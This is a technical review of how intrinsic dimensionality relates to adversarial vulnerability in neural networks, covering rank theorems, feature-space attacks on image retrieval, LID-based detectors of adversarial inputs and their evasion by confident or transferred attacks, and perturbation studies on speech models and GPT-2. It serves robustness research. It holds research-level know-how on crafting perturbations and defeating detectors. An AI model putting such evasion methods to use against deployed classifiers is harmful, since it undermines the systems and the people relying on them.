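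Their own result therefore has a different source. They study a two-layer network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The data form k clusters whose useful signal lies in d dimensions, and each cluster has a random shift in all D dimensions. After long training, the first layer's weights are weighted sums of training points, so they include these shifts. Along the off-manifold directions, the shifts act like constants on ordinary data, and the network classifies new data correctly, but an attacker can change the input along those directions.

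Haldar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an off-manifold attack succeeds with a Euclidean length of order

d/√(k·g·τ²),

where g = D − d and τ² is the variance of the shifts in each coordinate. They assume that τ² is at most of order d/D. If it equals d/D, the expression becomes √(d/k)·√(D/g). With d = 100, the second factor is 1.41 when D = 200 and 1.03 when D = 2,000, so a larger gap reduces the Euclidean bound only up to a point. The bound on the largest change to any one coordinate does go to zero, roughly as 1/√D, because the attacker can spread the same Euclidean length over more coordinates.

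These are upper limits on the smallest successful attack, so a smaller one may exist. At a fixed ambient dimension, the Euclidean bound rises with d, and in simulations with D fixed at 2,000 the networks became more robust as d increased. These results conflict with the LID claim partly because both the theorem and the simulations give the cluster centres a length of about √d, so the classes move farther apart as d rises. If we divide the bound by √d, keeping τ² equal to d/D, raising d from 20 to 200 increases it by only 5 per cent. If the shifts keep a fixed length instead, the relative bound still rises in proportion to √d.

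The most direct evidence for the role of the gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension comes from MNIST. Haldar and colleagues added a grey border to each image, which raised the ambient dimension but left every distance between images unchanged. LID and all neighbour ranks therefore stayed the same, so the LID result cannot explain why convolutional networks became easier to attack in Euclidean distance as the border widened. This effect then levelled off, as the paper's theorem suggests.

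They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet pictures at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The estimated intrinsic dimension rose only from 20.9 at the lowest resolution to 22.8 at the highest, but the networks became more vulnerable. For a move from rank 100 to rank 1, the rank formula predicts that this rise in LID would reduce the relative perturbation by only about 7 per cent. However, the experiment limited the change to each pixel value, and the same limit allows a perturbation with five times the Euclidean length at 320 pixels a side as at 64. Some of the extra vulnerability therefore comes from the larger perturbations allowed.

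### Input size and the norm

In 2018, Simon-Gabriel and co-authors gave a simpler reason to expect networks with larger inputs to be more vulnerable. Their argument uses only the ambient dimension, n, and assumes nothing about a data manifold. Networks usually start training with random weights that are smaller when there are more inputs, which keeps the signals inside the network at a steady strength. The output's sensitivity to each input value is then about 1/√n. If an attacker changes all n values by up to ε, each in the more harmful direction, the effects add up to about n·ε/√n, or ε√n.

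An image 224 pixels square has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so changing each value by the same amount can move a classifier's output about 7 times as far. For an input of n values, the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch distances, grows as √n when we measure a change by the largest difference in any one value. It stays about the same when we measure the change by its Euclidean length, because the squared sensitivities to the individual values add up to a constant that doesn't depend on n. Simon-Gabriel and co-authors proved the √n growth for untrained networks and found in experiments that it persisted after training, though stronger regularisation, which penalises high sensitivity, weakened it.

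This fits the enlarged MNIST images, where ordinary networks became more fragile even though a robust classifier was still possible. It may also explain part of the fall in mean squared error at higher resolution, because a given mean squared error, like a given limit per pixel value, allows a perturbation of greater Euclidean length when there are more pixels. The explanation depends on how training sets the weights, so a different training method could in principle remove the effect.

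### How quickly the vulnerable share grows

Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, asks how many more inputs become vulnerable when the attacker's budget rises slightly. The data lie on a manifold of dimension m, and each input has a minimum cost of attack. When the budget rises from b to b + t, the newly vulnerable share of the data grows in proportion to

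t^((m − d)/β).

Here d is the number of directions along the manifold in which the cost of attack stays the same to a first approximation, and β describes how sharply it rises in the remaining directions. The formula resembles the definition of LID, with this cost in place of distance from a query.

In the ordinary case, a smooth boundary crosses the manifold, and the perturbation needed for an attack grows steadily in one direction only. Then d = m − 1 and β = 1, so the exponent is 1 for every m. For example, when a flat boundary crosses a flat sheet, the newly vulnerable inputs form a strip whose width is proportional to t, whether the sheet has 2 dimensions or 200. Doubling a small increase in the budget therefore doubles the number of such inputs.

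Intrinsic dimension does matter if vulnerability starts at an isolated point. With d = 0 and β = 1, the vulnerable region grows as t^m, like the volume of a ball. Doubling t multiplies the region's share by 8 in three dimensions and by about a billion in 30, but for small t the share is far smaller in 30 dimensions. The ambient dimension does not appear in the exponent in either case, though it could affect the minimum perturbation needed for an attack and the constant multiplying the power of t.

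## What carries over to the feature space of a deep network

The theorems about neighbour ranks apply to any collection of vectors, including the activation vectors that each layer of a deep network computes from its inputs. The space of these vectors is the layer's feature space. In the features of ResNet50, LID is often above 30, which is high enough for small relative moves to reorder neighbours.

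But attackers edit pixels rather than features, and most networks never look up neighbours. The rank result therefore shows that a system built on a deep network is easy to fool only if three conditions hold:

1. The system's decisions depend on which stored points are nearest in feature space.
2. Some real input has the feature vector that the attacker wants.
3. A small move in feature space takes only a small change to the input.

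### Systems that search deep features

Image retrieval depends on neighbours by design. In *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019) attacked systems in which a convolutional network turns each image into a single unit vector. The system ranks stored images by the inner product of their vectors with the query's. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their inner product, so this ranking is the same as ranking by Euclidean distance. Copy detectors that work this way also depend on neighbours.

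Researchers also run k-NN on embeddings, which are feature vectors from a pretrained network. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports that k-NN on the image embeddings of vision-language models matched EfficientNetV2, a network trained on labelled images, but did worse than two stronger networks. *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* (2026) compares networks for satellite images partly by a vote among 20 neighbours and partly by retrieval. Both works are about accuracy rather than attacks, but they show that neighbour search on deep features is currently used.

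In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), Papernot and McDaniel defended a classifier by comparing an input with its nearest training examples in every layer and treating a prediction with little support among them as doubtful. The rank result applies to each of these neighbour lists. Furon notes that Sitawarin and Wagner, among others, have since scrutinised this kind of defence.

### Whether a network votes with its neighbours

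An ordinary classifier ends in a linear layer, which gives each class a score and picks the highest. The score of class i is w_i·h + b_i, where h is the feature vector and w_i and b_i are learned weights. If the network predicts class i, the distance in feature space from h to the boundary with class j is

[(w_i − w_j)·h + b_i − b_j] / ‖w_i − w_j‖.

This formula includes neither stored points nor LID. The rank result can apply to such a network only to the extent that the linear layer's decisions match those of a vote among neighbours.

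On unaltered images, a deep network's predictions often match those of a nearest-neighbour vote in its feature space. *DNN or k-NN* (Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro, 2018) compared networks with a vote among 30 neighbours in the layer before the output. For the deepest networks, the two agreed on almost every test image in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They agreed less when the networks overfitted, memorising their training data at the expense of accuracy on new images.

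In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) used only the nearest neighbour, which is closer to the setting of the rank theorems. In the last layer, that neighbour's label matched the network's for 99.8 per cent of 1,000 MNIST images but 88.1 per cent of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. In the first layer, the figure for CIFAR-10 was 32.8 per cent.

*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) reports an even closer match, with fewer than 1 disagreement in 10,000, for neighbours found after the softmax, which turns scores into class probabilities. Such a close match is almost guaranteed because inputs with similar probabilities nearly always get the same label. For CIFAR-10, this space also has only nine degrees of freedom, since the ten probabilities must add up to 1.

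A network's agreement with a nearest-neighbour vote on unaltered inputs is weak evidence that the network relies on neighbours. Two classifiers that are each right 95 per cent of the time must agree on at least 90 per cent of inputs, however they work. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a vote among five neighbours in the last layer of TabICL, a network that classifies rows of a table, matched 93.6 per cent of the network's predictions. The baseline, a vote among five neighbours in the raw data, already matched 81.7 per cent.

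Yadav and Chaudhuri also tested the role of neighbours more directly. They removed a test image's nearest training images, retrained the network and checked whether its prediction changed. On CIFAR-10, the prediction changed for 21.2 per cent of test images when they removed one neighbour and for 19.5 per cent when they removed 20. If the network relied on these neighbours, removing more of them should have changed more predictions, so most of the changes probably came from the randomness of retraining.

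According to Cohen and colleagues, Papernot and McDaniel found that the network's label usually matched the labels of an image's neighbours when the image was unmodified, but not when it was adversarial. An attack can therefore change a network's label without moving the image among neighbours of the new class in every layer.

The features do move towards the new class, however. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the great majority of adversarial images had features closer to the target class than the average distance between the two classes. But Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) found in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* that images altered only to change the label did not lie close even to their nearest neighbour among the training images in feature space.

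Neural collapse, a pattern seen late in training in which the features of each class bunch tightly around their average, shows why a network can agree with a vote among neighbouring points and still not be vulnerable in the way the rank result describes. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) explains that the linear layer's choice then approaches a simpler rule, which picks the class with the nearest average. A neighbour vote gives the same answer because all the nearby points belong to one class.

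An attacker has to move a point at its own class's average halfway to another class's average to change its label, which is a relative perturbation of 0.5 at any LID. With 5,000 images per class and ℓ = 30, the rank formula would give only 0.25 for making the 5,001st neighbour the nearest. The formula fails here because the gap between the classes breaks the power law it assumes. The closer a network comes to full collapse, the better it agrees with a neighbour vote and the less LID affects its labels.

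### What a move in feature space costs in pixels

A network's Lipschitz constant C limits how far it can stretch distances, so changing an image by a Euclidean length e moves its features by at most C·e. To move them by δ·x, where x is the original distance to the target's features, the attacker therefore needs

e ≥ δ·x/C.

Furon gives this bound without the factor x. Because δ is a relative perturbation, omitting x is correct only when x is 1. Including x also makes the bound independent of the scale of the features, since multiplying every feature by 10 multiplies both x and C by 10 and leaves the bound unchanged.

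Suppose an attacker wants to edit a picture so that it becomes the nearest neighbour of a fixed image instead of its 100th nearest. The LID at the fixed image is 30, so δ is typically 0.142. Let the two feature vectors have length 1 and an inner product of 0.5, so the distance between them is 1. If C = 0.1, the attacker has to change the picture by at least 1.42. For a picture with 150,528 values, each value typically changes by 0.9 of an 8-bit step. If C = 10, the minimum is 0.0142, or about a hundredth of a step per value.

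Both figures are lower bounds on the size of the perturbation the attack needs, so neither shows that a small perturbation is enough. A network with C = 10 may stretch distances by that factor only around other images, or only in directions that don't help the attacker. If it stretches distances by a factor of only 0.1 in the direction the attacker needs, the perturbation must have size 1.42, a hundred times the bound.

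The inequality is more useful to a defender, since a small C guarantees that no edit below a certain size can succeed. Proving a network vulnerable would require an upper limit on the size of the smallest successful edit, and so a guarantee that some image close to the original has the required features. If a network stretched all distances by the same factor and could produce every nearby feature vector, the relative perturbation would be the same in pixels as in features, and the rank result would carry over unchanged.

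### Missing images and cheaper routes

The feature vector that an attacker wants may not belong to any image because, as Furon points out, a network need not be surjective. For example, if a layer ends in ReLU units, its activations are never negative, so no image has a feature vector with a negative entry at that layer.

The feature vectors of length 1 used in image retrieval cause a similar problem. They all lie on the surface of a sphere, but the straight line between two of them passes through the inside, where no image's features lie, so an attacker has to follow the surface. In the example above, this lengthens the move from 0.142 to 0.161, so the rank formula's result is only slightly too low.

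The shortest path in feature space may also require a large change in pixels. Suppose a network multiplies pixel changes by 10 along one feature direction and by 0.1 along a perpendicular one. The edited picture's features are at distance 1 from the target's, offset by 0.71 in each direction. The attacker has to reduce the distance to 0.858.

The straight route moves the features by 0.10 in both directions. The stiff direction makes the required pixel change large, 1.01 in total. The attacker can instead move the features by 0.22 in the sensitive direction alone. This move is longer in feature space but requires a pixel change of only 0.022, about 45 times smaller. That change is still above the Lipschitz bound of 0.0142, which holds for every route because no successful move in feature space can be shorter than δ·x.

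### Images that imitate another image's features

Real attacks show that an attacker can bring an image's features close to those of many other images. Sabour and colleagues altered a source image to bring its features as close as possible to those of a guide image from a different class, while changing no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. People could see little or no trace of the guide in the altered image.

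The main test used a late layer, with 4,096 features, of the image classifier CaffeNet. On average, the attack reduced the image's distance from the guide to 12 per cent of the original. The altered image was often the guide's nearest neighbour. In a test on 100 pairs, the altered image and the guide had exactly the same three nearest neighbours in 71 per cent of cases.

The labels usually changed as well, although the attack was not designed to change them. CaffeNet gave the guide's label to 95 per cent of the altered images, and other networks gave it to 97 to 100 per cent of the images altered to fool them.

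This is strong evidence that small changes to an image can move its features a long way, but it doesn't show that high LID is the reason. If the power law held at all distances, covering 88 per cent of the way would bring a point from rank 1,000,000 to rank 1 at any LID above about 6.5. Furon distinguishes two weaknesses: networks produce features that are easy to disturb, and a small disturbance can reorder neighbours in high dimension. Sabour and colleagues' attack moved features so far that it hardly needed the second weakness.

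Sabour and colleagues' other results also show no simple effect of dimension. The attack came closer to the guide in a layer with 64,896 activations than in one with 43,264, but it came closest in the layer with 4,096. They call the relation "not straightforward", though they compared the number of activations rather than LID. When they replaced CaffeNet with a linear approximation around the source image, the attack never got closer than 80 per cent of the original distance. The network's sensitivity at the source image therefore poorly predicts how far an attacker can get.

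A small change to the input is not always enough for the attack to succeed. For some handwritten digits and low-resolution images, Sabour and colleagues had to allow changes so large that the guide became visible. The attack also often failed on the same CaffeNet layer after the network was trained further to recognise photographic styles.

Tolias and colleagues applied the idea to image retrieval. They altered a picture of a flower and used it as the query in place of a hidden image. When they knew the network, the altered flower retrieved almost the same results as the hidden image. In one such test with AlexNet, an early image classifier, mean average precision (a retrieval score out of 100) changed by at most 1.2 points on any of four benchmarks.

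In most of their tests, they set no limit on how much the flower could change, since it only served to hide the real query. But in one experiment they added a penalty for changing it. The feature distances and pixel changes below come from their averages.

| Weight on keeping the flower unchanged | Similarity to the hidden image's features | Remaining feature distance | Typical change per pixel value, out of 255 |
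|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.14 | 34 |
| 0.1 | 0.987 | 0.16 | 23 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.30 | 13 |
| 10 | 0.767 | 0.68 | 7 |

A closer match takes a larger change to the picture. An attacker who only needs to overtake a few rivals can stop at a looser match. High LID could help the attacker here, because the distances to the rivals are then nearly equal. Tolias and colleagues did not measure LID, so their results don't show how much it helped.

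The attack also depends on knowing the system. When Tolias and colleagues built it with AlexNet and ResNet18 and tested it on VGG16, the retrieval scores fell from between 38 and 86 to between 3 and 13. Even with the right network, an image size the attacker had not prepared for could lower the score by 20 points. Blurring the image during the attack roughly halved that loss. The rank formula doesn't cover these difficulties because it assumes that the attacker can already move the feature vector at will.

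*Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (2019) describes an attack that does the opposite, filling the top of the results with irrelevant images. It applies a single perturbation to many different pictures. This attack also targets neighbour relationships by changing pixels.

### How close the decision boundary is

For an ordinary classifier, we can measure an image's distance from the decision boundary directly in pixel space. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues did this for 100 CIFAR-10 test images in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026). For each image, they searched for the shortest change that altered the classifier's label, then for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, and so on until they had 50 directions.

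The boundary was close in many of these directions. For a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.25 changed the label of 98 of the 100 images along the first direction and 89 along the tenth. The boundary must also be curved, because if the boundaries with the nine other classes were all flat, there could be at most nine such directions, ignoring the limits on pixel values.

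Paiton and colleagues also found that the distance to the boundary grows slowly and smoothly as the number of directions rises. The method itself causes some increase, because each new search excludes the directions already found. "Dimension" in their results means the number of directions, not the LID of the data. They say their findings align with the 2017 paper by Amsaleg and colleagues, but they did not measure LID or compare data of different intrinsic dimension.

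Training made a much larger difference than network design. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the test on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a change of length 0.25 altered the label of only 12 images along the first direction and none along the tenth. Both networks were trained on CIFAR-10, so the LID of the test images in pixel space was the same for both.

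## How a perturbation changes the local dimensionality of the point it moves

The rank theorems concern the LID of a point before anyone attacks it. A second claim, from 2018, is that an attacked point has a higher LID than a clean one. Writers often conflate the two. For example, *GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) describes the 2017 theorem as a result about flipping k-NN labels and presents the high LID of attacked images as building on it.

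Two examples show that neither claim implies the other. In the first, a query lies on an evenly filled sheet with ℓ = 30. Moving it along the sheet, about 14 per cent of the way to its 100th neighbour, typically makes that neighbour the nearest. The query is still on the sheet, so this small perturbation succeeds while its LID stays at 30.

If data points lie one unit apart on a straight line and the query takes the place of one of them, its 20 nearest neighbours are at distances 1 to 10, two at each, and the Hill formula gives an estimated LID of 1.3. Moving the query 10 units perpendicular to the line adds 100 to every squared distance, so the neighbours stay in the same order and the move fails as an attack on their ranking. But the distances now range only from 10.05 to 14.1, which raises the estimated LID to 5.1, about four times its earlier value.

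The second example has a general form. If the query is at height g above an evenly filled sheet of dimension m, the number of points within distance r is proportional to (r² − g²)^(m/2), and so

r·F′(r)/F(r) = m·r²/(r² − g²).

The LID is twice m when r is 1.41 times the point's height above the sheet. When the height is only 5 per cent of r, the LID exceeds m by just 0.25 per cent. Moving a point off the sheet therefore raises its LID noticeably only if the move is fairly large compared with the distance to its neighbours.

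### The argument for a rise

Ma and colleagues first argued for the second claim. Suppose a clean image lies on a data manifold S whose dimension is far below the number of pixels. An attacker can change every pixel, and so can move the image in directions that S does not contain. The altered image very probably ends up close to S but not on it. Its theoretical LID is then the dimension of the surrounding region of adversarial inputs, which Ma and colleagues expect to be far higher than that of S.

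In practice one has to estimate LID from an image's neighbours, and Ma and colleagues expect the estimate to rise too. They reason that some of the neighbours will come from S, which is close by, but that if most of them did, the image would probably not be adversarial. They conclude that the neighbours must come from several manifolds, which together span more dimensions than any one of them.

Ma and colleagues do not use the 2017 theorem in this reasoning. They mention it once as motivation, noting that the perturbation needed to change the expected neighbour ranking tends to zero as LID and sample size grow, and again in their conclusion, where they call their account complementary to it.

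The argument has two weak points. An LID estimate depends on where the clean data lie around the altered image, not on how many ways the attacker could have moved it. The Hill formula also uses only distances, not directions. Adding a second sheet of the same dimension at the same distance from the query as the first doubles F at every radius and leaves r·F′(r)/F(r) unchanged, however many dimensions the two sheets span together. The part of the argument about distance from the manifold is sounder, because the query pushed off the line gained LID with only one manifold nearby.

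### Layer by layer

Ma and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN and attacked correctly classified test images in five ways. They also made a noisy copy of each image, with a random change as large as the adversarial one. They estimated each image's LID in every layer from its 20 nearest neighbours (30 for SVHN) in a batch of 100 clean images.

The strongest attack tested on CIFAR-10 searches for the smallest change that alters the label. LID did not separate the attacked images from clean images or their noisy copies at the input or in the 17 convolutional and pooling layers that followed. A difference appeared in the fully connected layers near the end and became large at the softmax, where attacked images had clearly higher LID than clean ones, while noisy copies had almost the same LID as clean ones.

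The formula for a point above a sheet suggests why LID showed no effect in the early layers. This attack moved images a Euclidean distance of only 0.37 on average. Even if the neighbours were 5 away and the whole change pointed straight off the manifold, LID would rise by only about 0.5 per cent, so the network has to magnify the change before it noticeably affects LID.

A perturbation can greatly increase the estimated LID at the softmax layer. Suppose a batch has ten images of each class, and the network puts nearly all of each image's probability on the right class, so that its output lies within 0.01 of the corner for that class. A clean image at one corner has ten neighbours within 0.01 and ten more about 1.41 away, so its estimated LID is at most 0.4. An attacked image whose probability is split evenly between two classes has 20 neighbours between 0.697 and 0.717 away, so its estimated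 LID is at least 37. High LID in this layer may therefore mean little more than that the output falls between classes.

Ma and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to pick out attacked images from their LID in all layers. They scored it by the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random attacked image above a random clean or noisy one. An AUC of 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

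| Attack | Mean Euclidean size | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 2.74 | 82.4% |
| Repeated steps, stopping when the label changes | 0.48 | 82.5% |
| Repeated steps, fixed number | 3.39 | 99.8% |
| Changes to selected pixels | 3.64 | 95.9% |
| Search for the smallest change | 0.37 | 98.9% |

The AUC ranged from 92.2 to 99.8 per cent on MNIST and from 87.6 to 99.7 per cent on SVHN. The size of the pixel change does not explain these scores, since the attack that changed the pixels least on CIFAR-10 was the second easiest to recognise. An AUC measures only how well LID separates the groups, so we can't infer from it whether LID went up or down in any particular layer.

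In *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (2024), Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues later tested the premise that attacked inputs leave the manifold. They approximated the data in each layer by the directions in which they vary most, then measured how much of each attacked input lay outside those directions. Attacked inputs were furthest off the manifold in the early layers of three vision models and three language models that generate text, but in the late layers of BERT and RoBERTa, which are language models that encode text.

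For image networks, this is the reverse of where Ma and colleagues found a difference in LID. The networks and measures differ, and a flat approximation can make a manifold's curvature look like distance from it. Still, the comparison suggests that being off the manifold is not enough to raise LID measurably.

### What a rising bound proves

Weerasinghe and colleagues set out to explain mathematically why an attack changes LID. They consider the original point a, the perturbed point b and a reference point c. Their main theorem gives a lower and an upper bound on the LID of b. They analyse moves towards and away from c separately, and conclude that the bounds, especially the lower one, rise with the size of the perturbation.

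When a perturbation of length e moves a point from a to b, the neighbourhood of a constrains that of b, because the triangle inequality puts every point within r of b within r + e of a. But this constraint alone cannot produce a lower bound that rises as e grows. Suppose the data around a grow as in 10 dimensions. The exponent of growth around b between radii 1 and 2 must then lie between 7.9 and 12.2 for e = 0.1, and between 5.8 and 14.6 for e = 0.2. The lower limit falls because the neighbourhood of a constrains that of b less as the perturbation gets larger.

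The bounds of Weerasinghe and colleagues can behave differently because they contain F_b, the distribution of distances from b itself. The LID of b is a property of F_b, which changes as b moves, so an expression that rises with e while F_b stays fixed does not prove that the LID rises. Their tighter lower bound for moves away from c does not follow from their main theorem, so it would need its own proof.

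The derivation assumes that LID is continuous, so as the perturbation shrinks, the LID of the perturbed point b approaches that of the original point a, and a tiny attack can barely raise it. A point leaving a thin sheet breaks this assumption, because the limit that defines LID does not exist just above the sheet. The bounds are also unstable when the perturbation is close to zero, which is the range that matters most because attackers try to keep their changes small.

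The experiments used 50 query points from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and both datasets showed the rise with perturbation size. Only 5.56 per cent of the moves on MNIST and 0.65 per cent on CIFAR-10 went towards c, so the "away" case covers nearly all of them. Geometry makes this likely. A move of length e brings a point at distance x from c closer to it only when the cosine of the angle between the move and the direction of c is above e/(2x). For random moves a tenth as long as x, about 8 per cent do so with MNIST's 784 pixel values and 0.3 per cent with CIFAR-10's 3,072.

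These results are evidence that large perturbations tend to raise LID. They are not specific to adversarial perturbations, because the three points involve no classifier and random noise could also produce b. However, in the experiments of Ma and colleagues, noise as large as the attack barely changed LID at the softmax layer. The bounds might still be informative about distances within that layer, where an attack moves a point much further than noise does.

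### Confident attacks and borrowed ones

The strongest attack in those experiments stopped as soon as the label changed. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) varied the attack's confidence setting, which controls how far the wrong label's score must exceed every other score. They used the networks that Ma and colleagues had released, and they trained each LID detector on the same attack and confidence used to test it, which should favour the detector.

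On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 89 per cent of attacked images at confidence 0, 65 per cent at 10 and 40 per cent at 40. The AUC fell from 99 to 83 per cent. The softmax example suggests that this happens because a more confident attack pushes the output away from the midpoint and into the corner of the wrong class, where clean images of that class surround it and the LID is low again. This can't be the whole explanation, because the attack with a fixed number of steps also goes well past the boundary, and Ma and colleagues detected it almost perfectly.

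Lu and colleagues then trained a detector on all five confidence settings at once. Even with five times as many attacked examples to train on, it caught fewer than 45 per cent of attacked images for every attack and setting on both datasets. This suggests that different settings alter the LID profile in different ways, which a single linear rule can't capture. If all attacked images shared a similar rise in LID, the extra examples should have helped.

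They also tried images altered to fool one network on a second network. On CIFAR-10, the second network's detector caught only 1 to 23 per cent of them. This failure is less severe than it looks, because most of the images did not fool the second network, which still classified 69 to 96 per cent of them correctly.

The MNIST results are harder to dismiss because, at confidence 40, most of the transferred images were misclassified without showing the LID profile that the detector had learned. The second network classified only about 5 per cent of them correctly, and the detector caught 36 per cent. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) likewise conclude that LID is not an adequate defence, and they ask whether a large LID is only a by-product of certain attacks.

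### Speech, text and gradients

To tell whether a rise in LID indicates an attack, researchers have to compare attacks with ordinary disturbances of the same strength. Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, two networks that learn from unlabelled speech, in *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*. They added either an attack or a harmless sound to 918 recordings at a set signal-to-noise ratio. At 0 decibels the disturbance is as strong as the speech, at 20 it has a tenth of the amplitude, and at 40 a hundredth.

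One attack was designed to distort the last layer's features as much as possible, and the other to introduce errors into the transcript. The table shows the change in LID relative to clean speech, averaged over all 12 layers.

| Disturbance | WavLM, 0 dB | WavLM, 20 dB | WavLM, 40 dB | wav2vec 2.0, 0 dB | wav2vec 2.0, 20 dB | wav2vec 2.0, 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on features | 16.03 | 6.71 | 1.71 | 10.11 | 2.70 | 0.76 |
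| Attack on transcript | 10.51 | 3.42 | 1.42 | 6.21 | 1.43 | 0.00 |
| Babble | 3.50 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 7.51 | 1.36 | 0.22 |
| Another speaker | 4.63 | 1.49 | 0.43 | 5.79 | 2.74 | 0.37 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.67 | 1.10 | 0.36 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In WavLM, both attacks raised LID more than any harmless sound did. In wav2vec 2.0, either babble or a second speaker raised it more than the attack on the transcript did at every strength tested. Gaussian noise is a poor comparison at 0 decibels because the researchers limited its strength without scaling it up to the target.

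Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a high LID is therefore not specific to attacks. They find the clearest gap between attacks and harmless sounds in the early layers, but Ma and colleagues found a difference only in the late ones. The two studies used different kinds of network, one that learns to classify and one that learns general features, and they also measured different quantities. Ma and colleagues looked for an attacked image's neighbours among clean images. In the speech study, the neighbours of a disturbed sound are other sounds with the same disturbance, so a rise in LID means the whole disturbed collection spreads into more dimensions.

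The measured change in LID also depends on the number of neighbours used. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues chose this number separately for each condition, partly to make the change large, which may exaggerate the rise. But for the attack on wav2vec 2.0 transcripts at 40 decibels, where the table shows no change, using a fixed 50 neighbours gives a rise of 0.55.

Perturbing text can also lower the dimension. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated dimension in GPT-2, an early language model, from the distances between each token's activation vector and its two nearest neighbours. Heavy random changes to characters, including typing errors, lowered the estimate in early layers, while replacing whole tokens at random raised it. When up to 30 per cent of tokens were replaced, tokens chosen to harm the model's predictions raised the estimate more than random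 tokens in the same positions. This comparison isolates the effect of the attacker's choice of token better than the speech study isolates the effect of attack, but it covers only one model, and any reader would notice this much damage to the text.

Razmjoo and colleagues report that a fall in dimension marks an attack. They measure the dimension of gradients rather than of inputs or activations. An image's gradient lists how each weight in the network's last layers should change to reduce the error on that image. They reason that attacked images lie where the error changes sharply, which confines their gradients to fewer directions. This doesn't contradict Ma and colleagues, because the gradients are a different set of points with their own dimension.

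On CIFAR-10, their method detected at least 92.7 per cent of images from each of five attacks, but by design its thresholds also put about one clean image in five outside the normal range. Computing the gradients also requires the true label. In the last layer, the gradient for the weights of class i is (p_i − y_i)·h, where h is the feature vector, p_i is the predicted probability and y_i is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the network gives the true class a probability of 99 per cent, every factor p_i − y_i is at most 0.01 in size. If an attack moves nearly all the probability to a wrong class, two of the factors are close to 1 in size. An ordinary mistake has the same effect, so the method may partly be detecting that the network is wrong, and it can do this only when the right answer is already known.

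## Dimension and robustness measured in trained networks

Researchers have looked for a link between a trained network's robustness and the dimension of the dataset, of a layer's activations, or of the region of inputs that the network assigns to one class. The clearest correlation so far is between robustness and the dimension of that region. Because the region's dimension is a property of the network, this correlation doesn't directly test the LID claim, which is about the data.

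### Datasets and classes

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Autoencoders with Intrinsic Dimension Constraints for Learning Low Dimensional Image Representations*, state that datasets of higher intrinsic dimension are more vulnerable to adversarial perturbation, and that within a dataset, classes of higher dimension are more vulnerable. Their experiments use autoencoders (networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it) and test neither claim. They cite Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, for the claim about datasets and give no separate source for the claim about classes.

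Pope and colleagues measured how many training images a network needs to reach a given error on new ones. They did not test adversarial attacks. They generated the images with BigGAN, a network that turns 128 random numbers into a picture, and controlled the dimension by letting 16, 32, 64 or all 128 of the numbers vary and fixing the rest at zero. They then trained ResNet-18 classifiers to tell two breeds of dog apart in these pictures. The classifiers needed more training images to reach the same error when the intrinsic dimension was higher. Resizing the pictures, from 16 to 256 pixels a side, hardly changed the number needed.

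These results are compatible with the claim about datasets, because a network with too few training images may also place its boundary badly and be easier to attack. But Pope and colleagues measured only ordinary test error, so their results are not evidence for that claim. Their work supports the claim about classes even less, because they compared pairs of classes rather than single classes.

Intrinsic dimension differs enough between classes to make a test worthwhile. Haldar and colleagues, who studied how the gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension affects vulnerability, estimate an intrinsic dimension of 18.3 for the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 and 24.4 for the trucks. For a move from rank 100 to rank 1, the rank formula gives a relative perturbation of 0.22 for aeroplanes and 0.17 for trucks. If labels behaved like ranks, trucks should be noticeably easier to attack relative to the distances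 between images. But the table with these estimates has no robustness figures for comparison.

The class-level evidence that Xiong and colleagues survey is about density, not LID. They report that Naseer and co-authors found that differences in density between classes predicted uneven robustness better than differences in the number of samples did. Density and LID can vary separately, as the earlier example of two equally dense neighbourhoods showed.

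### Label sharpness in photographs and medical scans

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, attacked networks trained on datasets of known dimension. They used four common image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and seven collections of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. On each dataset, they trained six convolutional networks to separate two classes, using 500 to 1,750 training images.

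Besides the intrinsic dimension of each dataset, they measured a property that they call label sharpness. They took 1,000 images and found the largest value of

|y₁ − y₂| / ‖x₁ − x₂‖

over all pairs, where x₁ and x₂ are the images and y₁ and y₂ are their labels, 0 or 1. The numerator is 1 when the labels differ and 0 otherwise, so label sharpness is the reciprocal of the smallest distance between two images of different classes. It was typically about 2.5 times as high in the medical datasets. This is plausible, since a small tumour changes the label of a scan but very little of the picture.

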